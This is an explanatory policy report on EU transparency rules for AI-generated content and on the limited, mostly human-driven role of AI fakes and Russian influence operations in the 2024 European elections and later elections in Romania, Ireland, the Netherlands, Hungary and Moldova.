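CELE's third worry is that officials could informally pressure platforms to take down lawful posts, because the guidelines allow national authorities to tell platforms about possible risks to an election. After civil society groups protested during the consultation, the Commission added a recommendation that authorities and platforms report openly on their contacts. Like the rest of the guidelines, this recommendation is voluntary, so it helps only if they follow it.

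The Commission had little leverage over some users and platforms. DFRLab describes an anonymous X account that used AI posters to attack the French government and had not signed any code. Telegram, where the Slovak recording first appeared, was not on the Commission's list of very large platforms in 2024. For smaller services, the guidelines could only be "a source of inspiration".

### The legal duty since August 2026

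Article 50 of the AI Act replaced part of this voluntary system on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), providers, which supply AI systems, must mark AI content, and deployers, which use them, must disclose deepfakes. The marks must be machine-readable, and deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

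The EU postponed one part through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay did not cover the disclosure of deepfakes. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the law also gives the Commission the power to supervise AI systems, such as chatbots, that are built into a very large platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves.

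On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Providers that sign it promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can and to offer a tool for detecting them (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Deployers promise to put a label or icon where people will notice it at once, normally inside the image or video itself. A label placed there is more likely to remain when the content is shared, as the Commission had asked in 2024. For obvious art or satire, the disclosure must not spoil the work.

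A political party that publishes a deepfake must now legally disclose it. A private person usually doesn't have to, because the AI Act does not count personal, non-professional use as deployment. Article 50 also does not require platforms to label what their users upload, and any such obligation still comes from the Digital Services Act.

Marks should make that job easier, since a platform can read them without the user's help. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which now puts an invisible watermark in text from its newer Claude models worldwide. This partly answers the question Jourová put to Google's chief executive about detecting AI text, since it can be done when the company that made the model cooperates.

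Kovalchuk also notes that a screenshot or a change of file format can break the link to a file's origin, and Anthropic warns that a missing watermark proves nothing. The Act doesn't reach foreign states or, in practice, anyone who runs a modified open-weight model (one whose files are free to download) on their own computers. It can still make commercial tools less useful to them. Some Russian operators bought ordinary OpenAI accounts in 2024, but they could switch to tools that leave no mark.

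### Labels in the campaigns of 2026

Two studies of local elections in March 2026 show that little had changed before the legal duty began. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) found no label on nine-tenths of the AI content that parties and candidates in 30 Dutch municipalities posted on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.

AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* (2024) found 51 AI images in that year's French campaigns, none of them labelled. The group's *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) checked the official accounts of French parties between 14 January and 14 March 2026 and found that most AI content was still unlabelled. The use of such content had spread from the far right to President Macron's party, Renaissance.

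The French study also found that posts lacked labels even when the image carried a watermark such as Google's SynthID. Detection was technically possible in those cases, although the platforms may have lacked access to a rival's detector.

Voters might believe an AI image just as readily when it has a label. The Commission told platforms in 2024 to base their labels on research, but the one study it cited as an example tested traffic-light ratings of how truthful political advertisements were. An AI label instead tells people how a picture was made, so a labelled Lega poster would still make the same claim about migrants. The TikTok video of the supposed Polish farmers would correctly carry no AI label, and viewers used to seeing labels on fakes might trust it more for that reason.

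## What part did AI fakes and Russian operations play in the June 2024 vote and in later elections?

Several Russian operations were active during the June 2024 campaign, but AI fakes were fairly rare, and nobody has shown that either changed the result. Romania later annulled a presidential election over a TikTok campaign in which coordinated accounts mattered more than AI. AI content became much more common in 2025, and politicians in the Netherlands and Hungary published AI fakes of their opponents.

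### The memo of October 2024

European Commission staff prepared a memo on the June vote under Jourová's authority for a meeting of national election officials on 11 October 2024. The Commission recorded no major operation "capable of disrupting the elections" and saw little use of AI. Highly manipulative deepfakes were rare. Cheapfakes with fairly obvious editing and pictures of politicians or events with misleading captions were more typical.

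Jourová had warned about AI fakes for more than a year, so she had no obvious reason to play them down. But the memo was also a judgment on the Commission's own preparations, and its threshold for disruption was high. An operation that took a few seats from one party would hardly have counted as disrupting an election in 27 countries.

### What the 4% figure measures

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers. Its *Final Report* (2024) found that about 4% of the disinformation that fact-checkers examined in the weeks before the vote contained AI content, compared with 5% in earlier months.

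EDMO's coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that a monthly questionnaire asks EDMO's member organisations how many fact-checking articles they published and how many of those concerned AI content. A share of 4% therefore means that about four in a hundred articles dealt with something AI had made or altered. The rest covered other false claims, many of them unrelated to the election.

The figure misses much of the AI content because fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what circulates, and they have to recognise AI content before they can count it. They also rarely see private messages and closed groups, where some people heard the Slovak recording. *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024), a study for the Kofi Annan Foundation, concludes that nobody can state the exact level of AI use in the campaign because even the platforms struggle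 to detect it.

A count of articles also doesn't measure how many people saw a fake or believed it. A fake with 500 views counts as much as one with 5 million, and millions of people can watch a video without believing it. The number of fakes can also grow while their share of articles stays the same, if fact-checkers publish more articles before an election.

The 4% figure is good evidence that AI content did not flood the public parts of the large platforms in the spring of 2024. It doesn't measure the harm from the fakes that did appear.

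### The Russian operations

The memo describes four operations in some detail. All four resemble the work of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company that ran influence campaigns for the Kremlin, according to an FBI affidavit and leaked internal documents. The boundaries between the four operations are unclear.

**Doppelganger** copies the websites of real news organisations and fills the copies with invented articles. Before the June vote, it impersonated 7 media outlets and used 47 other false outlets, mainly to reach people in France and Germany. Thousands of fake accounts on X and Facebook directed readers to more than 100 articles that mentioned the elections. In June, researchers found over 1,200 posts on X that fitted its pattern, with more than 4 million views.

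That is about 3,300 views per post, in a bloc with nearly 360 million eligible voters. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and some views may have come from people outside the EU or from other fake accounts.

Matryochka uses two groups of fake accounts. The first posts a false report, meme or picture of graffiti. The second quotes the post to journalists, public figures and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate.

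**Overload** used a similar method against about 800 fact-checking organisations and newsrooms, with posts on X and more than 200 emails. It aimed to waste their time and had some success, since fact-checkers published over 250 articles about fakes that its operators had made for them. Those articles may also have given the fakes a larger audience. They are another reason to be cautious about EDMO's percentages, because the operation influenced what fact-checkers worked on and therefore what they counted.

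The Pravda network, part of a larger system that French investigators call Portal Kombat, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels on local-language websites. It became active in 19 more EU countries in one week of March 2024. The memo counts 55 of its articles claiming that the election results were bad for Ukraine. Another 45 articles, some on other unreliable sites, said that the vote would change nothing.

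In one of the more alarming incidents, which needed no AI, hackers broke into the Polish Press Agency's website and published a false report that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had ordered a mobilisation of Poles to go to Ukraine. The story was very close to an example Jourová had given. The method resembled that of Ghostwriter, a long-running campaign from Belarus and Russia, but nobody had formally attributed the attack when the memo appeared.

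### How Russia used AI, and why the gain was small

Russian operators used AI mostly for routine production work. They generated articles, comments, translations and website tags, and credited the articles to invented journalists. Doppelganger's staff combined this with manual writing and editing. A related operation, CopyCop, also published YouTube videos with AI-generated faces and voices that imitated French and EU leaders.

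Meta found that AI had given these operations "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". OpenAI reported that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' audience, and Microsoft also judged the effect on the elections to be low. This is plausible because the main problems for such operations were keeping accounts on the platforms and getting real people to believe and share their posts, rather than producing text. AI could do little about those two problems in 2024.

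However, all three companies sell or develop generative AI, so they have an interest in this conclusion. OpenAI can see how people use its own models, but not how they use models that run on private computers.

AI may also have made the operators faster. President Macron called a parliamentary election on 9 June, with the first round only three weeks later, and new Russian-linked sites soon appeared in French. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) took this speed as a sign that AI was making misinformation outlets easier to create. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) reports that one such site had copied most of its 5,486 articles from an older, defunct site, which was probably part of Doppelganger and had used language models to help write them. The operators may therefore have launched the new site quickly by reusing old articles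 rather than by generating new ones with AI.

The fake that spread most widely was a video that Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, posted in February 2024. In it, a France 24 presenter, whose voice had been imitated with AI, seemed to report that Macron had cancelled a trip to Kyiv because Ukraine planned to assassinate him. According to Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, several features made the video easy to identify as a fake, but it gained significant attention after Medvedev shared it.

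### Other counts of the same elections

The European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament*, published in June 2025, agrees with the memo on AI. But it is hardly independent confirmation, because it repeats EDMO's 4% figure and the staff document behind it cites the memo as its source for saying deepfakes were rare.

The EU's diplomatic service detected 42 incidents linked to Russian information manipulation around the vote. The incidents became more frequent in the weeks before it, peaked between 6 and 9 June and continued afterwards. The peak fits Jourová's expectation about the last days of a campaign, although investigators were also watching most closely then.

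Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón provide a more independent check because they used researchers in eight member states, though they also drew on work by DFRLab and AI Forensics. They too found no significant and widespread use of AI. Most of the AI-generated content they found was still images, and far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy were among the most consistent users. Local branches of Germany's AfD, for instance, published portraits of young people who did not exist, with invented reasons for joining the party.

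They also describe TikTok accounts for three fictitious young relatives of Marine Le Pen. The anonymous creator had put fake faces on videos of real women, and some of the videos got more than 600,000 views. The creator called the accounts a social experiment to warn people about deepfakes and denied any political motive.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, counted only 11 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the European and French elections combined, and 16 in the British general election of July 2024, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). In a review of 482 news articles, DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, identified 14 cases in France alone between January and 12 July 2024.

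These numbers are compatible because they come from different counting methods. The Turing Institute counted only confirmed cases that had gone viral, whereas DGAP covered a longer period and included parody and voter profiling. The third count, of 131 unlabelled party images and other items from the same campaign, can include dozens of entries from one poster series. All three methods found far fewer fakes than many people had feared.

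The Turing Institute concluded that AI had no meaningful effect on the results. A safer conclusion is that nobody found such an effect. According to the staff document published by the Council of the EU, it "remains difficult to understand exactly how and if" disinformation affects voting.

### Did the precautions work?

The Commission's 2025 report reasonably credits the EU's preparations with helping the elections run smoothly. Platforms had rehearsed their response to fakes, fact-checkers published daily bulletins, and an EU video warning voters about manipulation was displayed 217 million times on social media. Forgers may have given up on some plans, and voters may have ignored fakes that would otherwise have fooled them, though both effects would be hard to observe.

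But the absence of major incidents could also mean that the danger was small from the start. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper on AI in the 2024 elections, argues that people had overestimated its influence. According to the paper, it is hard to change many people's minds at once, or even to reach the voters one wants to persuade, and voters' personal and economic circumstances affect their choice more than anything AI produces.

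Two facts support this second explanation. Parties and platforms often failed to label AI content, so labelling can't have contributed much. Britain, where the Digital Services Act does not apply, also saw few viral fakes, and they had no visible effect on its election result. The comparison with Britain is weak, though, because the large platforms often apply the same policies in many countries, and several had promised to act against election fakes worldwide.

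A proper test of the precautions would compare similar places that voted with and without them. The EU introduced most of the precautions everywhere at once, so no such comparison exists for June 2024.

### The liar's dividend

Counts of fakes also miss the liar's dividend. The memo mentions this risk but gives no example from the campaign.

The conditions existed for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón cite a 2024 British survey in which fewer than one in ten people aged 16 or over felt confident that they could recognise a deepfake. Someone who can't tell the difference may believe a fake recording, but may just as easily believe a politician who says a real one is fake. Public warnings about deepfakes, including Jourová's, could make such a claim more believable. To measure this, researchers would have to look for denials of genuine recordings,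 which fact-checkers' statistics on AI content do not include.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who praised Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10%, and he had declared no campaign spending. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

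Two days earlier, President Klaus Iohannis had released intelligence documents on the campaign. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and alleged that one supporter had paid $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu.

This case mainly involved coordinated accounts and hidden payments. Georgescu's most popular videos showed the real Georgescu giving his real views, but the deception was about his popularity. Accounts that act together can cause TikTok's recommendation system to promote a candidate's videos and make users think he is hugely popular. People or simple software can run such accounts without generative AI. The court listed the opaque use of "artificial intelligence" among its reasons, but it did not identify a deepfake that had misled voters.

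Russia's role is also less certain than many accounts suggest. The documents compared the methods with Russian ones but offered no public proof that Moscow controlled the network. The Romanian site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu.

Nobody has measured how many votes the TikTok campaign won, but at least some of Georgescu's support was real. After the authorities barred him from the new election in May 2025, George Simion, a nationalist who appealed to the same voters, won about 41% in the first round. Simion then lost the second round to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest.

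### The rise of AI content in 2025

The AI share in EDMO's figures soon rose above 4%. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, AI content led the month's false news for the first time, according to the list of briefs in BECID's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 60 is out*. The share set a record in October, when EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 53* (2025) covered 1,722 articles. It set another in December, at 252 of 1,605 articles, or 16%, according to EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Is on the Rise* (2026).

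The fourfold increase is too large to dismiss, although the December figure has the same weaknesses as the earlier one and fact-checkers may have become more alert to AI. EDMO says AI content is widely shared partly because emotional videos bring in advertising income and partly because it is useful to extremists and hostile states. It adds that Russian war propaganda increasingly relies on AI because convincing fakes have become quick and cheap to make.

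### Ireland, the Netherlands and Hungary

Ireland had the clearest case of a last-minute deepfake. A few days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. In it, the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, appeared to withdraw from the race. It drew tens of thousands of views before Meta removed it, and nobody has publicly identified its maker.

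Connolly denounced the video at once and won with about 63% of the vote. She had led the polls, so the fake did not decide the outcome, but no study measured whether it kept some of her supporters from voting. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists attempts to reduce turnout among the new uses of AI in that year's elections.

Shortly before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed that two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) were running a Facebook page with AI images they had made of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the Labour and Green alliance. One image showed police leading him away in handcuffs. The page had more than 100,000 followers, some of whom responded with death threats. Timmermans went to the police, and Wilders apologised.

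Both parties lost seats, but many other things changed during the campaign, so the result can't show what effect the images had. No one is known to have measured their effect on votes. The threats were harmful regardless of the result.

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used AI more openly. In October 2025 Balázs Orbán, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's political director (no relation), shared an AI video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, seemed to support pension cuts. Magyar announced a criminal complaint. In February 2026 the party's Budapest branch posted an AI film in which a small girl waits for her father and soldiers then execute him. The film was meant to suggest that an opposition victory would take Hungary into the war.

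The girl's film was propaganda with invented characters and didn't falsify anyone's words. The Magyar video was a deepfake in the full sense because it attributed an unpopular policy to a real candidate. No reliable count is known of how many people saw either one. Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election, so the campaign failed in its main purpose, though it may have won or kept some votes.

### Who used AI most

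Most of the visible AI content in these EU campaigns came from inside the country concerned, much of it from parties. Meta reported a similar pattern for manipulation more generally, with most of the threats on its services to the June 2024 elections being domestic. It named Croatia, France, Germany, Poland and Italy as the main locations, and found small networks of fake accounts linked to local candidates or campaigns.

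Russia's use of AI is harder to see because much of it goes into text and fake accounts. Euronews reported that before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, Russian operators built copies of Western news sites, paid "engagement farms" in Africa to spread the articles, and used AI bots to flood comment sections with attacks on the EU and the pro-European governing party. The party kept its majority.

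Fact-checkers may never cover a comment from such a bot, because it often expresses an opinion rather than a testable claim. Domestic parties, by contrast, usually publish their AI images under their own names. The available counts therefore probably understate Russia's share of AI use, though nobody knows by how much.
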